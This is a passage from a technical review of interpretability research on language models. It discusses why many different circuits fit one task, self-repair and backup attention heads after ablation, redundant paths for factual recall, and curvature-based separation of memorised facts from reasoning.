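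If that is right, the circuit reaches the correct answer through a head that opposes that answer in normal runs. The table above would also be puzzling, because two of the three edges belong to this head, and cutting them should help the model if it has any effect.

### Why many circuits can fit one task

Suppose four edges add 3, 1, 2 and 2 to the correct answer's lead, and the decision needs a lead of 4. The sets {3, 1} and {2, 2} both suffice, though they share no edges. A real model has thousands of edges and many more ways to reach the required total.

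Chen and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They leave out layer normalisation and assume that each edge adds its own term to the residual stream, with roughly the same effect on the output scores whichever other edges are present. They also assume that the full model's top-scoring answer leads by at least $\gamma$ and that a circuit changes every score by less than $\gamma/2$. The circuit then gives the same answer as the full model, because the changes are too small to close the gap between the top score and any other.

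The rest is a counting argument. Under these assumptions, a circuit's effect on the scores is the sum of its edges' effects. Divide the range of possible sums into boxes of width $\delta$. If there are more circuits than boxes, two circuits must fall into the same box and have nearly the same effect. This is certain when

$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

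where $E$ is the number of edges that can be removed, $s$ the number in each circuit, $B$ the largest effect of one edge on any score, and $D$ the number of scores that have to match. If the boxes are crowded enough, one of them must also contain two circuits with little overlap.

The argument has a serious gap because two circuits in the same box can agree with each other without agreeing with the model. In the toy example, combining the 1 with either of the 2s gives 3, so these two circuits agree perfectly, but both fail. The theorem avoids such cases by assuming that the circuits' scores are close to the full model's, which is much of what one would want to prove.

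The counting also works only for a limited set of prompts, because $D$ is an exponent and each extra score at least doubles the number of boxes. The theorem counts one removable edge for each head and MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most $2^{156}$ circuits. Scoring two names on each of 78 prompts gives at least as many boxes as circuits, so the guarantee no longer holds. Dividing the model more finely, into 32,500 edges, raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

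The toy also differs from GPT-2 in what happens when one circuit is removed. In the toy, {2, 2} still produces the right answer after {3, 1} is removed. Removing circuit A from GPT-2 leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges, but accuracy falls to 46%. Perhaps B can't work without the 96 edges it shares with A, or perhaps the rest of the model interferes with it. Either way, B doesn't take over from A, so this pair isn't redundant in the sense of a function surviving the loss of a part. The search favoured circuits whose removal breaks the task, so it may have missed circuits that the model could spare.

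### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can test every possible circuit instead of relying on a search. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for networks that compute simple logical functions. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

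Researchers found 85 circuits in one network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning logic gates, such as AND and OR, to its neurons. On average, 536 different assignments were consistent with a circuit's activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

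Each of the 85 circuits, though, needs at least one of the three edges into the output neuron, so at most three could be completely disjoint. Most of the variety must come from circuits that overlap heavily.

Widening a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once lowered the number, at least up to four functions. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not apply to language models.

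They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If the goal is only to predict or control a model's behaviour, several explanations that do this equally well may be enough, but they are not enough to show how the model computed its answer.

### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits that look different also behave differently. Its main task is copying. The prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word and ten more words, then repeats the first five. The model should then output the target word.

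The researchers kept this task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

The circuits seem to specialise when compared by their edges. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands, by a small but statistically reliable 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. In models with more than 70 million parameters, circuits for rare words were also larger. On their own, these results might suggest that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

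The researchers then took the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges improved performance on words from other bands 81 to 97% as much as on words from their own band, which suggests they were not very specialised. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in models above 70 million parameters.

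The edges common to *all* conditions are distinct from that majority core. They keep 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. So the larger models can complete the circuit with some different edges in different conditions, even if the computation stays the same.

In another experiment, which didn't depend on the circuits, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, this changed the output to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. The rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band.

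To check whether these tests would have detected a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue indicating which to follow. The model had to copy a word from the prompt under one cue, and ignore the prompt and use a memorised table under the other. In six of the ten trained models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that looking up the table depended on MLP blocks.

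The circuit tests detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, and circuits for different rules by 21%, compared with 14% expected from their sizes. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This check makes the word-frequency result much more convincing.

This control is still an easier case than the one Chen and colleagues raise, because its two rules give different answers, so a circuit for one should fail on the other. Two methods of copying would both give the right answer for rare and common words, so their circuits could transfer perfectly. Transfer therefore shows that the circuits don't specialise by frequency, but not that they all work in the same way. A harder control would be a model trained to have two separate routes to the same answer.

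The heads involved are better evidence for one mechanism. The edges common to all conditions involve a disproportionate number of previous token heads and induction heads, which together form a well-known copying mechanism. In Pythia-1B, this shared core includes every head the researchers classed as an induction head.

Transfer was also broad in a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, at 94 to 99%. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger in this experiment, so their larger size in the copying task may be specific to that task.

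The researchers suggest that tiny differences in the prompts can change which dispensable edges ACDC chooses. This would explain why 87 to 93% of the edges specific to one band appeared in only one of its three runs. Their results directly support two sources of this variation, unstable searches and the existence of several valid small circuits, so they don't attribute all of it to redundancy in the model. They consider independent pathways inside the model possible but unproven, and say that testing for them would require removing several circuits.

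### Keeping an edge or keeping a whole part

Researchers may miss these differences, depending on how they run the circuit. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected, while *source-level* evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any part with at least one selected edge.

Edge-level and source-level results can differ greatly. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all conditions copy about 12% of the targets correctly at edge level and about 97% at source level, an inflation of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the inflation is 22 points.

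Chen and colleagues tested their circuits at edge level, so this kind of inflation doesn't explain their perfect scores. Source-level evaluation would have hidden their finding, because circuits A and B each use around 70% of the nodes, and restoring all of those nodes' outgoing edges would turn both circuits into most of GPT-2.

### From a standalone circuit to the intact model

Chen and colleagues write that their circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation". This is true in the sense that every edge carries a signal in a normal run, but an edge may behave differently alongside 32,000 others than it does alone. The three-edge circuit is probably an example, with a head that pushes the output toward the right answer in isolation and away from it in the intact model.

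Setting most of a model to zero changes the inputs to whatever remains. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, studied how much this matters by altering known circuits while keeping their size the same. They compared circuits in pairs, checking which came closer to the full model's output distribution and which more often gave the right kind of answer on new prompts. For a task about completing years, the two criteria disagreed on 4.4% of pairs when the removed edges carried values from other prompts, and on 53.4% when those edges were set to zero. For a task about indirect objects, disagreement rose from 6.1% to 19.5%.

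This comparison is a little unfair to zeroing, because Geng and colleagues always used values from other prompts when they measured answers. They also restored selected signals from the intact model, which reversed 96 of the 100 persistent disagreements they had picked out. A circuit's apparent quality depends on the values in the rest of the model, and zeros are especially unnatural values.

The other problem is how little the task asks of a circuit. To count as correct, it only has to rank one name above another. Chen and colleagues provide the most informative test of this themselves. They ran Edge Pruning with two objectives, one that rewarded the right answer and one that required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token:

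| Task | Objective | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges in every run | Edges in an average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Right answer | 0.064 | 35 | 320 |
| Indirect object | Full distribution | 0.340 | 226 | 499 |
| Code documentation | Right answer | 0.109 | 329 | 1,749 |
| Code documentation | Full distribution | 0.344 | 1,570 | 3,428 |

The circuits overlap much more when they have to match the full distribution. Their larger size explains little of the increase, since chance overlap would be under 1% on the indirect-object task and about 5% on the code-documentation task.

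Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra edges preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. Some of them surely do, because the objective includes thousands of irrelevant words. But it also rules out shortcuts that rank the right name first and get everything else wrong. Much of the variety among circuits therefore seems to come from using objectives that constrain so little of the model's output. The stricter objective doesn't identify a unique circuit either, since an overlap of 0.34 is still far from 1.

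*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) names the two possibilities. An explanation is *underspecified* when the evidence doesn't rule out enough alternatives, and a behaviour is *overdetermined* when several pathways can each produce it. The paper describes overdetermination as the main problem for circuit research, but the table suggests that underspecification contributes too.

It also recommends repeating an analysis on a network with random weights. A learned mask has 32,500 switches to adjust, and a flexible enough search might assemble a circuit that the model never uses as a unit. If the same search could build a working circuit out of an untrained GPT-2, finding one in the trained model would be much weaker evidence that the model uses it.

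In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), three searches for the circuit that represents whether something is alive, each using different random seeds and examples, found circuits that overlapped by 80 to 100%. This agreement doesn't prove that the circuit is unique, because a search that always picks the same one of two interchangeable routes would also return the same circuit every time.

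On this evidence, GPT-2 contains many sets of edges that can each solve the indirect object task alone. This doesn't show that the intact model solves the task in many separate ways. Showing that would require two circuits that each keep the model working when the other is removed, and A and B don't meet this test.

### Reasoning tasks and larger models

Almost none of this work concerns reasoning. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* covered only two simple tasks and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

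The closest evidence comes from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), in which Rai, Geva and Yao studied addition and three other tasks using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They asked whether different examples of a task need different circuits, while Chen and colleagues looked for several circuits that solve the same examples.

They first mixed two tasks on purpose. One was addition, and the other was tracking objects in boxes. A prompt might put a key in one box and a rose in another, then leave the model to complete a sentence about what the first box contains. In Llama, the circuits had these faithfulness scores, where 1 matches the full model:

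| Examples used to find the circuit | Addition | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit handles both tasks, and one cannot tell from its scores that it is a mixture. Of its edges, 98% were in at least one of the single-task circuits. A faithful circuit for "addition" could likewise combine several ways of adding, as one would expect from the bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B.

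Rai and colleagues then made variants of each task, for instance by changing the wording or the number of items, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits for sequence copying transferred in both directions in all nine pairs, which fits the results from Pythia.

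Edge overlap again predicted behaviour poorly. Its median was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways and 55% for pairs that transferred only one way.

Only five of the pairs were for addition, all from Llama. Three transferred in both directions and two in only one. These results show no sign of completely separate circuits for different kinds of sums, but the sample is very small and covers only single-token numbers. None of these studies searched for low-overlap circuits for addition or logic in a large model. Edge Pruning has found circuits in a model with 13 billion parameters, so repeating such a search from different starting values and comparing the results should be feasible.

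## What happens when part of a circuit is removed?

Removing circuit A from GPT-2 small broke the model's performance on a task that circuit B could do alone. But switching off all three name movers, the best-known heads for the same task, leaves the model preferring "Mary" by almost the usual margin. Other parts of the model make up most of the loss by changing their output within the same run, which researchers call self-repair.

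In 2022, Wang and colleagues discovered that a model can compensate for losing part of a circuit. When they disabled attention heads called name movers, other heads, the backup name movers, took over. They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks with redundant parts.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made the heads in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLP blocks, which normally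 lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

### Direct effect, total effect and repair

The total effect of a part is how much the output changes when researchers ablate it and everything downstream recomputes. Its direct effect is how much the output would change if every other part kept its normal activation. Since the residual stream is a sum, researchers can compute the direct effect by passing the part's output straight through the final matrix, with the normalisation held fixed.

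Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define repair as the difference between the two:

$$\text{change in output} = \text{change in direct effect} + \text{repair}$$

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.5. The rest of the model has then repaired the other 1.5, or three quarters of the loss. If the logit had risen, the repair would have exceeded the loss. If it had fallen by 3.0, the repair would be −1.0, because later parts of the model that depended on the head do worse without it.

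This measure works only for parts that affect the answer directly. The S-inhibition heads in the name circuit mostly influence other heads, so their direct effect is small, and the formula can't show how well the model compensates for their removal. Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their work. The limitation also matters for reasoning, because the rule-locating heads in the logic circuits act through later heads too.

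### Where the repair comes from

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair by ablating one attention head at a time on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. A typical head matters on only a few tokens, so they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in their later layers, in three ways.

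The simplest is rescaling. Just before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that helps the right answer usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it shortens the stream and lowers the divisor to $S'$. Everything left in the stream then counts for more. For a head with no other parts after it,

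$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in direct effect. If the right answer has a logit of 10, the head supplied 2.0 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.05, the change is 0.5 − 2.1 = −1.6 instead of −2.0. The model has recovered 0.4 logits although no other head or neuron has done anything differently.

In the second mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, later parts stop suppressing the answer. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.4, for a net contribution of 0.6. Without the head, the neuron stops subtracting, which repairs 1.4 of the lost 2.0, so the score falls by only 0.6. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most, out of 11,008 in the final layer, made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over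 40% of cases. The neuron that repairs the most can vary. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens.

Finally, other heads can take over the removed heads' job, as the backup name movers do. These backups also copy names in ordinary text when the model is intact. Rushing and Nanda also made them copy names on the name task by giving them the residual stream that the main name movers read. The main heads' output, or something computed from it, therefore seems to suppress the backups in a normal run.

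| Mechanism | Example | Share it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | The final normalisation enlarges what is left | About 30% of a head's direct effect |
| Less suppression | A neuron stops subtracting from the answer | No overall figure |
| Takeover | Backup heads copy the name | No overall figure |

The 30% is a share of the head's direct effect, so in the earlier example it would be 0.6 logits, or 40% of the 1.5 logits repaired. It is also a rough average, as the raw ratios were so extreme that Rushing and Nanda limited each one to between 0 and 100%. They present the result as an indication that the mechanism matters rather than a precise measurement.

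In the Chinchilla model, the balance between the other two mechanisms depends on the depth of the ablated layer. Later attention layers contribute more when the ablated layer is early. When it is layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response comes from MLP blocks suppressing the answer less.

Repair is also noisy. Two heads in Pythia-410M were repaired on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the original effect. Another head had a sizeable direct effect, but that effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablating the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

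### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

Methods that test heads one at a time cannot distinguish a useless head from a backup that has no effect in the intact model. To find such backups, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, first ablate each head in the intact model and record how much the output changes. They then remove the main heads and repeat the test on all the others. A head whose effect has grown is a candidate backup.

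On the name task in GPT-2 small, removing the three main name movers raised the eight backups' combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. The margin between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues then compared removing groups of heads with adding up the damage from removing each head separately:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Loss when removed together |
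|---|---|---|
| Three main name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone does little harm, but removing both does about twice as much harm as one would predict from the separate tests, as one would expect from redundant parts. But with all eleven heads removed, the model keeps half of its original margin and still picks the right name 71% of the time. Either some of the copying must happen elsewhere, or other parts must compensate when the backups are removed.

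The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing. When Gong and colleagues added the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups, the gap between the circuit's response to losing the name movers and the full model's response shrank from 0.47 to 0.24. The circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped by hand left a slightly larger gap of 0.30.

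The evidence from other circuits is weaker. The method's ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of heads, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the researchers removed the four strongest induction heads, then ten more heads chosen by their method. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads, but a refined version of attribution patching that used only the intact model did about as well on average. The new method also requires the main heads to be known already, and for reasoning they rarely are.

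### Why would a model repair itself?

The Chinchilla result shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still have encouraged it in GPT-2. Self-repair is puzzling because nobody ablates heads in ordinary use, so spare heads look like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may occasionally break parts of the network, which would favor models that can tolerate such damage. They call this "natural dropout" and present it as a conjecture.

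Rushing and Nanda favour the explanation that repair is a side effect of each layer improving on a rough answer left by earlier layers. On this view, when several heads can copy a name, the later ones don't need to if an earlier one already has. If an experimenter ablates the earlier head, the name still needs copying when a later head reads the residual stream, so the later head copies it. They found some support for this in GPT-2 Medium, where certain heads contribute less when their own output is added to their input. But they also found that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, so the explanation can't cover every head.

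Layers also correct each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the vectors that different layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the vectors from neighbouring layers partly cancel, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). Vectors from layers further apart generally don't cancel. OLMo 7B learned the pattern between 5% and 21% of the way through training.

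The correction also adapts. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes pushed in the same direction the missing layer would have. An ordinary correction mechanism can therefore look like repair when someone intervenes. This mechanism can't explain all repair, though, because GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads, is one of the two model families without this pattern.

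Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that nothing switches on after an ablation. In their view, some parts push against the main signal all the time, and removing the signal merely releases that pressure. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One or two neurons in each model carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers adjusted these neurons' signal, $\lambda$, from its normal value (1) through no signal (0) to the signal for the opposite answer (−1), and measured how much each later part supported the right verdict:

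$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The "own" term is what the part contributes without the signal, and $\gamma$ is the part's response to the signal. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an own term of −0.33 and a $\gamma$ of −0.73 on true statements. It therefore contributes −1.06 in a normal run, −0.33 when the signal is gone and +0.40 when the signal is reversed. If a backup stayed idle until the signal failed, its contribution would stay flat and then rise.

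Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small, the researchers adjusted two name movers and looked at ten later heads from the name circuit. Seven fitted the formula, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Five of the seven were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

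These results support gradual responses over sudden ones, but they don't show that the backups oppose the right answer in a normal run. A negative slope only means that a head contributes more as the signal weakens, which is also true of a head that already helps a little and then helps more. The backups behave this way in the measurements by Gong and colleagues, where their direct contribution starts at +0.57. The straight line is also an approximation. Ahmad and colleagues report that a slightly curved line predicted the held-out measurements better.

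Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, compared with 30% in Rushing and Nanda's study. The interventions differ enough to account for the gap. Ahmad and colleagues exchanged one ordinary activation for another, which does not necessarily shorten the stream, while Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with something unrelated.

### Several paths to one fact

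Layers can also substitute for each other in factual recall. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) investigated which layers must process the name in prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" before the model can answer "German".

The researchers first found how early the model could stop processing the name. When they copied the name's vector from one layer into all later layers, the model still answered correctly from about layer 5 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen3 8B. To find layers they could skip, they then sent the vector for "Angela Merkel" through a few chosen layers and filled the same positions in the layers between with activations for "Bill Gates". If the model still answered "German" instead of "English", those layers were unnecessary. At each step, they skipped as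 many layers as possible.

To find an alternative path, the researchers ran the search again but let it finish deeper in the network. They used 2,000 prompts per model, all of which the model answered correctly:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
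| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Prompts with a working hybrid path | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The lengths count the initial vector as one step. A hybrid path joins the early layers of the main path to later layers of the alternative one. Hybrid paths work for a third of the prompts, which suggests that some layers do interchangeable work, at least for those facts.

Because the skipped layers carry information about the wrong person, an alternative path works without the main-path layers it skips. But an alternative path only has to differ from the main path, so the two may share layers. Hochman and colleagues also don't know whether the model uses the deeper paths in a normal run or they are left over from training. The depth of the paths also depends on what fills the skipped layers. When the researchers used the latest vector from the path instead of "Bill Gates", Llama's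 alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average, almost four layers deeper.

### Backup or artefact?

Some apparent repair may be an artifact of putting the network in an unnatural state, especially by zeroing a head. In Pythia-160M, only the final normalisation comes after the last attention heads, yet zeroing one of them could raise the right answer's score even when the head had been helping. Replacing a head's activation with its average can also create an unnatural state. Ahmad and colleagues found that for name mover 9.6 in GPT-2 small, the average activation fell outside the range between the two normal values for 40% of the prompt pairs.

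Several checks help to separate a backup from an artefact, and the backup name movers do well on all of them:

| Check | Result for the backup name movers |
|---|---|
| Hold the normalisation fixed | About 80% of the growth in their effect remains |
| Remove three other heads that do similar damage | The backups no longer stand out from other heads |
| Hold the backups at their normal output while the main heads are off | The margin falls by a further 0.57 |
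| Look at undamaged runs on ordinary text | They sometimes copy names there too |

The first three results come from Gong and colleagues and the last from Rushing and Nanda. The backups' direct contribution had grown by 1.11 logits, but the loss was only about half that, at 0.57, so other parts probably compensate for some of this intervention too.

Few other examples of self-repair have gone through all these checks. The rescaling in Pythia would fail the first one. A neuron that stops suppressing an answer is a real part of the model's computation, but calling it a backup would be misleading because it never performs the missing head's function.

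All three mechanisms, though, can make a part look less important than it is. A head that supplies 2.0 logits can look as if it supplies 0.5, so a small drop after ablation does not show that a part was idle. Rushing and Nanda note that circuit discovery can tolerate some of this error, because it only involves deciding whether a part belongs in the circuit, and the most important parts matter far more than the rest. That holds when repair is partial, but not for the main name movers, whose losses when ablated separately add up to only 0.30 of a 2.57 margin. Comparing direct with total effects, or removing the suspected backups at the same time, would reveal the problem in that case.

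### Self-repair in reasoning

Direct tests of self-repair on reasoning tasks are hard to find. The closest is *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026), which used ten small transformers, each with four layers of four heads, trained to sort lists of numbers. The test lists were longer than any in training. Ye selected parts whose gradients suggested they were important but whose ablation did little harm. Removing one of these parts lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing all of them from a network at once lowered it by 43.8 points. In two networks, accuracy fell to zero.

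The joint loss is closer to four times what the separate results predict than to the 14 times Ye describes, because Ye compares a whole group of attention heads with a single head. The ten networks had 35 such heads between them, or three to four each, so adding up the separate losses would predict a drop of roughly 11 points. The larger joint loss is still strong evidence of redundancy, but it doesn't show self-repair. Ye didn't measure whether the remaining heads changed their output, and heads that all did the same work in every normal run would give the same result.

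The ablations of arithmetic heuristics and of reading heads in deduction don't show whether other parts of the model can take over the work of the removed parts. In their logic puzzle experiments, Hong and colleagues held the heads outside the circuit at fixed activations, so they could not have seen those heads take over. Someone could test this by ablating the fact-processing heads, letting the rest of the model run freely, and checking whether other heads begin to attend to the facts.

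## How is reasoning tied to stored knowledge?

Hong and colleagues put every fact their logic puzzles needed into the prompt, but most real questions also depend on facts the model learned in training. If a model stores those facts separately from its reasoning, someone could remove them and leave the reasoning intact. But if it must look up one fact before the next, it may need to store the same facts in more than one place.

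### Cutting memory out of the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a division in the weights, not in heads or neurons. They used the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights move slightly in some direction. If a model has memorised a passage word for word, some directions are very sharp for that passage, because a tiny change stops the model from reciting it. But each passage has its own sharp directions, so their curvature nearly disappears when averaged over many texts. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 for one passage in 10,000 and 0 for the others has an average curvature of 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1, so the memorisation direction looks ten times flatter.

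To estimate this average for a weight matrix $W$, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B and recorded the inputs to the matrix, $a$, and the gradients at its output, $g$. From these they computed two matrices:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ those of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Then $W$ splits into pieces, each of which reads one input direction and writes to one output direction:

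$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

The curvature of each piece is roughly $\lambda_i\mu_j$. It is high if the piece's input direction is often active and the loss is sensitive to its output direction. Merullo and colleagues kept the pieces with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three MLP weight matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model.

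| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93 to 99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74 to 86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66 to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3 to 16% |

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model's accuracy fell from 78% to 65% when it answered from memory, but only from 76% to 72% when it had the relevant Wikipedia page. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. The model could still name a country's largest city about as well as before, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%.

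The edited model's arithmetic broke down. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote the same steps as the original model up to "20 + 80 + 160", but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

One would expect this if the model adds with a bag of heuristics. A rule that helps with only a few sums barely affects an average over ordinary text, so its weights look flat. But the method Merullo and colleagues used measures how widely the model uses a piece of its weights, and a rarely used piece isn't necessarily a memory. They point out that rarely used directions could equally hold precise and sophisticated mechanisms, such as the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described.

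Some of the evidence that logic survives is weak, because the model was close to guessing before the edit. On a test of formal fallacies, its score went from 54% to 52%, where guessing gives 50%. The evidence is more convincing on puzzles about who is lying, where the model scored 82.4% before the edit and 82.8% after, and on Boolean expressions, where its score rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

The edit also changed only MLP blocks, but the logic circuits that researchers have mapped consist mainly of attention heads. Logic may have survived because it uses widely shared weights, or because the edit didn't change the parts it depends on most. Trimming the attention weights in the same way would help tell these explanations apart.

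Even on the favourable reading, the experiment shows separation in only one direction, because nobody removed the logic and checked whether the memory survived. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) tested both directions in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. They compared the activity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, then disabled the parts that were more active for one kind. Disabling the recall parts lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning parts lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling random parts lowered both by 2%.

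With only 30 questions of each kind, a drop of 15 percentage points is four or five answers. The layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18 out of 28, while 15 layers between 3 and 25 favoured recall, which doesn't fit the abstract's claim that reasoning depends on deeper layers. A model can also answer some of the reasoning questions from memory, such as one that states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The curvature study is much better evidence that recall and reasoning are partly separate.

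### Two copies of every fact

Even if a model kept facts and logic in separate weights, that would not settle how it combines two stored facts. A question such as "Who is Bob's boss's best friend?" involves two lookups, which researchers call hops, and Bob's boss is the bridge entity between them. To answer such a question, a transformer seems to need a second copy of its facts in later layers. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* counts bits to test whether transformers need this second copy.

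With $N$ people and $R$ kinds of relationship there are $NR$ facts. Each fact picks out one of $N$ people, which takes $\log_2 N$ bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 people. The possible schemes need

$$\underbrace{NR\log_2 N}_{\text{one copy}}, \qquad \underbrace{2NR\log_2 N}_{\text{two copies}}, \qquad \underbrace{NR^2\log_2 N}_{\text{every two-hop answer}}$$

For 1,000 people, this gives:

| What the model stores | 4 relationships | 17 relationships |
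|---|---|---|
| One copy of the facts | 40,000 bits | 169,000 bits |
| Two copies | 80,000 bits | 339,000 bits |
| Every two-hop answer separately | 159,000 bits | 2,880,000 bits |

Two copies take up half as much space as the full list of answers when there are 4 relationships, and less than an eighth as much when there are 17.

Earlier work found that transformers can store up to about 2 bits per parameter. A model's size therefore limits how much it can have memorised, and its accuracy can be used to work out how much it must have memorised under each scheme. The researchers trained models of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on invented people, each with 17 relationships and 4 other attributes, such as a birth city. When the models answered directly, the results fitted the 2-bit limit far better if the models stored two copies of the facts than if they stored one copy or a full list. When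 the models wrote out the bridge entity first, they learned more than two copies would have allowed and came close to the limit for one copy. This makes sense because the written name goes back in at the first layer, where the model can use the same table again.

These measurements are rough. The measured limit was about 1.6 bits per parameter for one-hop questions, and a mismatch could mean that either the limit or the assumed scheme is wrong.

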